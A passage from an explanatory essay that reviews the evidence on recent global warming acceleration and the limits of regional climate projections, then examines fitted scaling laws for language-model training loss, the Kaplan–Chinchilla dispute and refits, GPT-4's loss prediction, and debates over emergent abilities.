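From 2011 to 2025 the surface warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade, twice the earlier rate. Hausfather notes that observations are now further above the CMIP5 models than they were below them during the slowdown. The choice of years again affects the trend, because 2011 had a strong La Niña and 2024 an El Niño.

Foster and Rahmstorf estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun had raised or lowered the temperature, and subtracted these effects from five temperature records. They then tested whether warming since 1970 could have followed a straight line. They couldn't rule this out in the raw data, but in the adjusted data they rejected it with more than 98% confidence for every record. When they allowed the line to bend once, it fitted best with the bend in 2013 or early 2014, followed by warming of 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending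 on the record. A smooth curve fitted to the same data gives a present rate of only 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade. Both fits show acceleration, but Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that their estimates of the current rate cannot both be right.

Critics have focused on the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. The statistician Robert Lund made a similar point to Live Science, in *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'*, and sees no statistical evidence of a sudden speed-up. Hausfather told Live Science that scientists widely agree there has been some acceleration, but that it is unclear how much of the past decade's extra warming is internal variability. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) supports the finding of acceleration with a more flexible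 statistical method, and treats its physical cause as a separate question.

Other estimates of the current rate are lower. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015 study says* cites two estimates of 0.27 °C per decade, from Hansen for the years after 2010 and from Forster and colleagues for 2015 to 2024. The rule from the previous section suggests that known physics can explain a rate of about this size. Foster and Rahmstorf cite research finding that human forcing rose by 0.4 W/m² per decade in the 2000s and by 0.6 W/m² in the 2010s, mainly because aerosol pollution declined. With a transient response of 1.8 °C, those figures give 0.19 and 0.29 °C of warming per decade. A lasting rate of 0.36 °C per decade would be harder to explain, although aerosol forcing is too uncertain to rule it out.

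Warming also speeds up in the models. Lenssen finds that CMIP6 models, excluding the hot ones, warm by an average of 0.18 °C per decade from 2000 to 2012 and 0.30 °C per decade from 2013 to 2025. Individual runs vary so much that the trends for the two periods overlap, which suggests that even a real acceleration of this size would be hard to detect in a single record.

### Temperatures in late 2026

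The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) put the average temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the 1850 to 1900 level in *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). A new El Niño has strengthened since August, and the WMO expects it to reach record strength by December. Baddour (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, that the world had just spent its first full week above 2 °C and that the month was on course to be the warmest November on record.

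Experts who agree about the long-term trend disagree about whether 2026 will beat 2024 as the hottest year. On 2 June Hausfather gave it a 26.6% chance, while Hansen (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, expected it to happen. The WMO's figure for 2024 is 1.55 °C, according to the Korean article *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나* (Jeong, 2026). For 2026 to pass that, its last three months would have to average about 1.79 °C.

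A record year would be weak evidence about the old projections, because El Niño can raise the temperature of a single year without changing the trend. The 1.5 °C limit in the Paris climate agreement refers to a 20-year average for the same reason. The average of the CMIP3 models, from about 2004, crosses that limit around 2030. Foster and Rahmstorf calculate that the world will cross it between 2026 and 2029 if warming continues at its recent pace. Foster has stressed that this is conditional and not a prediction. If the recent pace lasts, the CMIP3 average will have put the crossing one to four years too late.

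## Why regional climate is harder to project than the global average

A climate model can correctly project how much the whole planet will warm and still be badly wrong about one country's warming or rainfall. These regional errors can last for 50 years. They come partly from faults in the models and partly from chance, and the part due to chance would remain even if the models were perfect.

### What averaging removes

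Winds and ocean currents carry heat from place to place. If they happen to bring more Arctic air than usual to the United States for a decade, American winters will be colder, but milder air will have gone elsewhere. Because moving heat does not change the total, much of this internal variability cancels out in the global average. Some of it remains, as when El Niño releases heat from the ocean into the atmosphere.

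Averaging would reduce variability even if regional fluctuations were unrelated. If the world had 25 equal regions whose temperatures each varied independently by about 1 °C, the global average would vary by only about 0.2 °C (1 ÷ √25).

Conservation of energy also limits the global average, because the Earth as a whole gains or loses energy only at the top of the atmosphere. It does not determine a single region's share of that energy, because many patterns of wind, cloud and rain are compatible with the same global total.

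### Large ensembles

To find out how much of a regional trend is chance, modellers run one model many times under the same scenario, starting each run from a slightly different state. The set of runs is called a large ensemble. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years*, analysed 40 runs of an American model. Every run began in 2000 with the same ocean, land and sea ice, and had the same rise in greenhouse gases. The modellers varied only the starting state of the atmosphere, which they took from different days in December 1999 and January 2000. The atmosphere keeps traces of its starting state for only a few weeks, so after that the runs had different weather.

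The average of all 40 runs shows the forced response, the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside causes. Subtracting that average from a single run leaves the internal variability. The table shows the results for some contrasting runs over the contiguous United States.

| Change from 2010 to 2060 | Forced response | Internal variability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature, run with least warming | +2.1 °C | −1.3 °C | +0.8 °C |
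| Winter temperature, run with most warming | +2.1 °C | +1.3 °C | +3.4 °C |
| Summer temperature, a cooler run | +2.1 °C | −1.0 °C | +1.1 °C |
| Summer temperature, a warmer run | +2.1 °C | +1.2 °C | +3.3 °C |
| Summer rainfall, a dry run (mm per day) | +0.13 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| Summer rainfall, a wet run (mm per day) | +0.13 | +0.31 | +0.44 |

American winters warmed four times as much in one run as in another, even though both used the same physics and emissions. Rainfall is even harder to project, because chance affected even the direction of the change. A second ensemble, 17 runs of a German model, had a similar range of trends.

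Across the same 40 runs, winter warming averaged over all the world's land varied only between 0.38 and 0.45 °C per decade, while the American range works out at about 0.16 to 0.67 °C. Regional variations partly cancel out in the global average, and some of this cancelling is visible within North America. In the run with the least winter warming, internal variability cooled the United States and southern Canada but warmed Alaska and northern Canada.

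Forecasters cannot remove this uncertainty by measuring today's climate more carefully. Deser and colleagues note that even the slow fluctuations of the Pacific and Atlantic can be predicted less than about ten years ahead. *Certain uncertainty* (2020) contrasts this uncertainty, which will remain, with the differences between models, which could shrink as the models improve.

### Patterns that modellers foresaw

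Some regional patterns are strong enough to stand out from the noise. In 1989 Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan published a projection from a model that joined the atmosphere to a moving ocean. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) compared the model's map of warming when CO2 had doubled, after about 70 years, with the observed change between 1961–1990 and 1991–2015. The model's changes were about five times as large because actual CO2 had not come close to doubling, so they rescaled the maps and compared only the patterns.

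In both maps, land warmed faster than the neighbouring ocean, and the far north warmed most, mainly because of the feedback from melting snow and ice. The model also got the seasonal pattern right, with strong northern warming from late autumn to spring and little in summer. The Southern Ocean around Antarctica hardly warmed in either map, a result that was unexpected in 1989. In the model, deep mixing there carried heat away from the surface. The match was weaker in the northern North Atlantic, where the model had a marked minimum in warming that was less pronounced in the observations.

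Stouffer and Manabe found the agreement surprising because the real forcing was probably distributed differently around the world from the model's. They inferred that the pattern of warming may not depend much on where the forcing acts. If so, a modeller can get the broad pattern right without knowing exactly where aerosol pollution, for example, will be.

This was a real forecast, but the two men were checking their own model, mostly by comparing maps, and winter data for the seas nearest Antarctica were too sparse to use. The Southern Ocean result also looks less secure when a small warming is distinguished from a small cooling, since "little change" covers both. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ocean's surface has cooled slightly since 1979 and that models rarely reproduce this.

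Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce past trends in 27 features of the climate, from humidity to storm tracks. They rated ten as successes, seven as partial successes (the right direction but the wrong amount), six as clear mismatches and four as uncertain. Arctic warming itself is a success, but Arctic warming relative to the rest of the planet is only a partial one, because models may understate how much faster the Arctic warms. Most of these comparisons are easier tests than the one from 1989, because the modellers supplied estimates of the forcing that had actually occurred.

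### Telling a model's error from bad luck

A mismatch between a model and observations may have causes other than a wrong response to greenhouse gases. The model may have too little internal variability, or modellers may have given it the wrong forcing. The observations may also be wrong, or researchers may have compared quantities that aren't equivalent. For example, several studies reported that extreme winter cold was becoming more common in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models. The apparent increase came from changes in where and when people took measurements. Once researchers accounted for these changes, both models and observations showed a decline.

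Simpson and colleagues add that mismatches are probably easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance. Even if the models were perfect and each of the 27 features were an independent test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one or two would still fail on average.

### The tropical Pacific

The best-known mismatch is in a strip of cool water that runs along the equator from Peru into the western Pacific. In most models, the eastern Pacific warms more than the west over the last few decades, which reduces the temperature difference between them. Instead, the difference has grown. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations of the years 1979 to 2023. Only one had a trend as strong as the average of a leading set of observational estimates, and only 20 reached even the lowest estimate in that set.

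Planton, Vialard and colleagues tested whether climate simulations fail to match recent equatorial Pacific trends because the models have too little natural variability (*Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, 2026). They found that this is partly true, because models rarely produce extreme El Niños. But correcting for it raised the share of simulations that match the observations only from under 1% to about 5%. The researchers therefore consider chance alone a very unlikely explanation.

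Statistical methods for separating the forced trend from chance give conflicting answers. *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies* (Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that researchers had first tested on model runs, where the right answer is known. The methods with the steadiest estimates attribute most of the mismatch between modelled and observed trends to chance, but they are trained on climate models and inherit the models' errors. The methods with less of this bias give noisier estimates and attribute most of the mismatch to errors in the models' forced response. Wills and colleagues give more weight to the less biased methods.

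The mismatch has also grown over 27 years, Richard Seager says in Aronsohn (2025), *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*. His group at Columbia University argues that the observed pattern is a response to CO2. Many scientists had expected the cool strip to catch up once a natural fluctuation passed. The later years were a test of that expectation, so this is better evidence than a mismatch found by searching old data.

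Researchers have proposed several possible causes of the mismatch between modeled and observed warming patterns in the Pacific. Wills and DiNezio (2026), in *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models*, link it to a band of rain south of the equator that appears in many models but not in reality. Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, point to the influence of the North Atlantic.

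The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* reports that a third group has reproduced the observed pattern. The group's model divides the ocean into boxes 5 km wide, small enough to contain the eddies that carry heat towards Antarctica. In the simulation, these eddies carried less heat as the climate warmed, and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean cooled. The cooling spread north, strengthened the trade winds and produced more low cloud, which cooled the eastern Pacific further. One successful simulation could be luck, and the group has not yet established which features of the model produced the result. Still, the main cause of the mismatch is more likely to be model error, with a smaller contribution from chance.

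### The tropical upper air

When moist tropical air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat several kilometres up. When the surface warms, the air high above it should therefore warm even more. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, reports that all 39 models in his comparison show this air warming faster than the average of weather balloon, satellite and reanalysis data (a reanalysis combines many kinds of weather data with a model). He attributes this to the way models represent thunderstorms, and thinks their water vapour feedback is too strong.

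The mismatch is real, but the fact that all 39 models warm more than the observations is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every model is compared with the same real world, so if chance has held back its tropical warming, most models will exceed it together. If the real world were one more run from the same set, it would warm least of the 40 one time in 40. The temperature records have also had problems. Early records showed little warming aloft, and better ones were closer to the models, but a recent revision to the satellite record with the most warming has widened the gap again.

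Simpson and colleagues attribute the gap to a combination of chance, errors in the forcing, models that are too sensitive to CO2 and remaining faults in the data. When Thomas, Kang and colleagues made a model follow the observed Pacific temperatures (*Climate impacts of tropical Pacific SST trends in boreal winter*, 2026), the tropical upper air warmed less, in line with the reanalyses. Model error probably explains much of the gap, but much of that error may come from the models' errors in Pacific temperatures rather than from a separate fault in the water vapour feedback.

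### Heat in western Europe

Summers in western and central Europe have become hotter and drier faster than the global average, and heat extremes there have increased more than they typically do in models. Researchers have linked this to changes in the winds. Whether models underestimate the trend depends on the area and the measure, however. In *Confronting Earth System model trends with observations*, a presentation with the same title as the review she co-wrote, Shaw counts the trend in European summer heatwaves from 1979 to 2020 as a success for the models.

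It is unclear whether the winds changed by chance or the models share a fault. O'Reilly, Befort and colleagues find in *Projections of northern hemisphere extratropical climate underestimate internal variability and associated uncertainty* that modelled winds outside the tropics vary too little from decade to decade. Chance could therefore produce larger trends in Europe than the models' spread suggests. But models also fail to reproduce the stronger winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951 and the recent increase in summer high-pressure systems that stall over Greenland. Three failures around the same ocean suggest a common fault more than chance, but they are not independent, which weakens that evidence.

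Models can also overestimate regional warming. In the American Midwest, the hottest day of the year has warmed less than in most models. Researchers attribute the difference partly to chance and partly to more intensive farming, which many simulations leave out.

### Regional rainfall

When researchers combine data from the whole world, models broadly match observations that the heaviest rain has become more intense. They match less well on where rain has increased. Across the tropics, the contrast between wet and dry regions has grown more than in most simulations, though newer rainfall data may change that finding. *Regional climate change* (Shaw, Arias and colleagues, 2024) contrasts monsoon rainfall with Arctic warming, which models did predict.

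Chance can often explain why the observed rainfall trend in one place differs from the trend in models. In the American summers in the table, internal variability was more than twice as large as the forced response. Chance is a weaker explanation when models err in the same direction across many regions. In dry regions, for example, models simulate the air near the ground becoming moister at nearly the rate at which warmer air can hold more vapour, but observations show no rise on average, which points to model error.

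The Pacific error also affects simulated rainfall far away. Seager says that a cool strip that fails to warm favours drought in south-western North America and East Africa and wetter conditions in the Amazon. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, imposing the observed Pacific temperatures made simulated rainfall trends more accurate in South Asia, southern Africa and the Americas.

### How large the error is likely to be

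Models have projected the global average well despite these regional failures, but the two are partly linked. Simpson and colleagues show that models in which the eastern Pacific warms more also tend to warm more globally. The real world has warmed more overall than this relationship would predict from so little warming in the eastern Pacific. If modellers corrected only the Pacific, their models might therefore warm too slowly. Some of the agreement on the global average could come from regional errors that offset one another.

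Modellers can at least estimate the size of the regional error in advance. Someone planning for American winters could take the forced warming of 2.1 °C by 2060 and allow for 1.3 °C either way, the full range of the 40 runs. That range reflects only chance variation, so the planner would also need to compare several models, and widen the range if the models vary too little, as O'Reilly and colleagues find. Even a spread across many models can be too narrow. In the tropical Pacific, 494 of 495 simulations fell on the same side of the observed trend.

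## The fitted laws behind AI training loss

Developers predict a large language model's training loss by training many small models, fitting a formula to their losses and extending it to models that are too expensive to train more than once. Nobody can yet calculate the loss from first principles, the way climate scientists calculate the forcing from CO2. The fitted formulas have worked well enough to guide some very large training runs. However, several formulas can fit the same small models almost equally well and still predict different losses for the large one.

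### How researchers make a scaling law

Two choices determine how much compute a training run needs. One is the size of the model, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The other is the amount of data, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

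In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They plotted the loss on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by equal factors, and the points lay close to a straight line. Such a line represents a power law, in which doubling the input always changes the output by the same percentage. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data. A model's size affected the loss far more than its shape did. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

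A computer fits the formula by searching for the constants that bring its curve closest to the measured losses. It starts from many guesses, improves each one step by step and keeps the best result.

### Why two teams disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used their laws to work out how a developer should use more compute. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the compute. The earlier advice had influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On the later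 estimate, a model of that size needed 3.7 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues worked at DeepMind, which already had a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters. They used the same amount of compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. The team had correctly forecast which model would be better, though not a particular loss. In one of their three analyses, the largest runs had used about 200 times less compute than Chinchilla, so the forecast went well outside the range of the data.

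Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the way Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the method step by step. The table shows the exponent that links the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

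| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method, repeated | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for very little of the gap. Most of the gap came from problems that distorted the results for small models more than for large ones. When counting computation, the 2020 team had left out the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. This layer does roughly 10% of the computation in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but 90% in the smallest. The 2020 team had also raised the learning rate so slowly at the start of training that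 small models reached their best stopping point before the warm-up was over.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the difference to how parameters were counted. They used the 2022 formula to simulate models as small as those of 2020, and left out the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that the 2020 team had published after its own correction. Pearce and Song also showed that, with this count, the best model size does not follow a power law. A power law approximates it well over the range that the 2020 team studied, but extending the fit beyond that range can give wrong predictions.

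### The formula and what it predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The term with N is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss that comes from limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

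L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, would give

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The same constants give Gopher a loss of 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, its extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09.

These differences look tiny. A model with a loss of 1.94 typically gives the right token a probability of 14%, and one with a loss of 1.81 gives it 16%. A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model better at useful work. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that performance on some tasks stalls or gets worse while the overall loss falls smoothly.

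The 2020 laws had no floor term E. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data. In their law for compute, the loss falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase. At that rate, a hundred times the compute would lower a loss of 1.94 to 1.54, which is below the 2022 formula's floor. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the exact constants.

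### What the refit changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the 2022 fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these runs badly, partly because of rounding. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. The computer search for the constants had also stopped too early, as the 2022 team later confirmed. This made the constants look far more certain than they were. Error ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

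The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It leaves out five runs that had very little text for their size and that the formula could not fit. The table shows the loss each version predicts if size and data grow equally from Chinchilla's, calculated for the refit with its unrounded constants.

| Compute compared with Chinchilla | 2022 fit | 2024 refit | 2024 refit including the five runs |
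|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.94 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 times | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

The gap between the 2022 fit and the main refit grows from 0.04 to almost 0.10 as compute rises 10,000-fold. For a hundred times the compute, the 2022 fit predicts a loss slightly below the refit's floor, its estimate of the loss with unlimited compute. The two may still be consistent, because the floor has a standard error of 0.03. But adding five unusual runs to the other 240 raises the floor by 0.07, nearly as much as the refit predicts the loss would fall with a hundred times more compute. There are good reasons to leave those runs out, but a long extrapolation that depends this much on five runs is fragile.

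The practical advice from 2022 has held up better than the constants. The refit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the 2022 constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the advice robust. But for runs of 10^26 operations or more, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

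The uncertainty remains even with a more careful search. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) ran the standard search on four real sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When all these curves were extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this gap came from poor searching, because the standard fits missed the best possible match by 2% to 180%. But on an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best match still differed by a factor of 75.

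Those factors matter less to someone who only wants to predict the loss. The curve is so flat at large scales that an error of a few hundredths in the loss corresponds to a manyfold error in compute. A developer can therefore predict a model's loss quite accurately and still badly misjudge how much compute a slightly lower loss would require.

Other formulas are also in use. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative based partly on the 2020 laws. When researchers fitted both to a full set of runs, their errors in the longest extrapolation were nearly the same. With a more limited selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the alternative's. But the Chinchilla formula did better in a variant of the full test, so neither formula is clearly superior.

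### The prediction of GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast of a large model's loss comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. The result was very close to the prediction. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, describe this kind of forecast as an engineering goal that lets developers plan and budget for a model in advance.

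This is much better evidence than a curve fitted to known results. But OpenAI announced the prediction only after it had come true, and did not publish the model's size or compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Companies also have little reason to publish failed predictions, and one published success does not show how often the method works. The conditions were also favourable, because OpenAI controlled both the small runs and the large one and could keep the method the same.

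### Attempts at a theory

Existing mathematics did not predict the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for much simpler networks suggests an exponent of 1/2 for model size, and that the best known guarantee for the training method suggests the same for data. Their fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. With exponents of 1/2, ten times the parameters and data would cut the model-size and data terms of the loss by 68% each. With the fitted exponents, the cuts are 54% and 48%. Researchers have since tried to derive the exponents in at least four ways.

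Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the geometry of the data. They picture a model as dividing the range of possible inputs into small regions and approximating the right answer in each. If the data vary in many independent ways, or dimensions, it takes many more regions to make each one slightly smaller. The resulting exponent is about 4 divided by the number of dimensions. The theory explains why the loss follows a power law and why the exponent is small, but calculating the exponent requires the number of dimensions, which researchers estimate from trained networks. The fitted exponents also imply different numbers of dimensions, about 53 for the 2020 value of 0.076 and about 12 for the 2022 value of 0.34.

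*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If how often skills are needed follows a power law, with a few needed constantly and most very rarely, then the combined need for the skills not yet learned also falls as a power law, and so does the loss. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the sum of many sudden drops as the model learns each skill. However, this explains one power law by assuming another. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills, so researchers have only tentative evidence of how often each one is needed.

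In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. When the overlap is strong, the loss from interference is inversely proportional to the model's width, so doubling the width halves it. According to Pearce and Song, the number of parameters grows roughly with the cube of the width if a model keeps its proportions. Together, these relationships give an exponent of 1/3 for model size, close to the fitted 0.34 and 0.35. The argument does not give the floor, the constant A or the effect of data.

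*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent measurement. It calculates the exponent for data, without adjusting any constant, from two properties of text that researchers can measure separately from a model's scaling curve: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how much a longer stretch of preceding text reduces uncertainty about the next token. The calculated exponent matched the curves of models that the researchers trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Those models were small, and the theory does not cover the effect of model size or the height of the floor.

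### What can be measured independently

The number 5.35 in the forcing formula for CO2 comes from measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared radiation, not from temperature records, so past warming is an independent test of the calculation. In the Chinchilla formula, all five constants come from measurements of training loss, which is also what the formula predicts.

The floor E could in principle be measured another way, because it is a property of the text rather than the model. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of English passages, and estimated from their guesses that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. With tokens of 4.3 characters, the average in the 2020 study, this corresponds to a loss of 1.8 to 3.9 per token. The fitted floors lie near or a little below the bottom of that range. This is reassuring, but the range is far too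 wide to choose between 1.69 and 1.82, and the estimate also depends on the kind of text used.

The constants A and B are less promising candidates for a derivation. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the corresponding constants in their laws depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. The exponents are the best candidates, at least if the recent work on language statistics extends to large models. A demanding test would be to measure those statistics in a new collection of text and publish the exponent they imply before training models on it.

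Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. The comparison is apt because engineers can rely on a gas law within tested conditions without knowing why it works, but they can't use it to predict when the gas will turn into a liquid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model rather than as a universal theorem".

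Climate modellers could still calculate more than 2 °C of warming for doubled CO2 without their tuned values. Without their fitted values, AI researchers could count the operations in a training run, and perhaps calculate a scaling exponent, but they could not predict the loss.

### Signs that the curve is about to bend

Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their laws eventually contradicted each other, because the law for compute predicted a lower loss than was possible under the law for data. The two predictions crossed at about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers expected their laws to fail at or before that point. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The conflict arose because the 2020 advice was to increase data very slowly, and following the 2022 advice largely removed it. The conflict did show that something was wrong with the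 laws, but it did not mean that progress was about to stop.

Researchers can also fit the small, medium and large runs separately to see whether the slope changes. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve this way, so very small models led to different predictions from larger ones. But when Porian and colleagues improved the training settings, the loss fell a lot in small runs and only a little in large ones. Badly tuned small models therefore make the curve look steeper than it is, and extending that curve overestimates how much the loss will fall in larger runs.

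As the loss approaches the floor, each increase in compute lowers it less. On the 2024 refit, Chinchilla was 0.16 above the floor, and a model with a hundred times the compute would be 0.07 above it. A forecaster needs an accurate value for the floor to know how much improvement remains. An error of 0.03 would be more than 40% of the larger model's remaining 0.07.

A shortage of new text would be easier to foresee, because anyone can compare the amount a planned model needs with the amount that exists. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that making the best use of compute for a model with 10 trillion parameters would require about 216 trillion tokens. Their formula cannot be used to predict what would happen if a developer had to reuse text to reach that number, because all the training runs it was fitted to stopped before completing one pass through their data.

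## Whether abilities can be predicted from training loss

Developers can forecast a model's training loss fairly well, but people want to know what the model will be able to do. For some tasks, researchers can now predict a model's score to within a few percentage points, mostly when smaller models in the same family can already do part of the task. Loss predicts scores much less accurately if the smaller models score near zero or if developers trained the models in different ways.

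### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities. On the task testing each ability, small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better.

A standard example is GPT-3's performance on a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

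Experts can misread such a flat line. The Word in Context benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

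The amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary, and Wei and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition in models trained with about 9 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed to add four- and five-digit numbers without such steps. Similarly, training on written instructions made Google models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the benefit from smaller models with a different design.

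### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
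|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

If researchers give credit for each correct step, the score rises steadily from 5 to 9.5, but if they give credit only for a perfect answer, it stays near zero and then rises steeply. Small tests exaggerate this effect. A model with p = 0.5 gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear unable to do the task.

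Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The models' scores jumped when only exact answers counted. When the researchers counted how many symbols needed changing to correct each answer, the scores for the same answers improved smoothly. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as p^n predicts.

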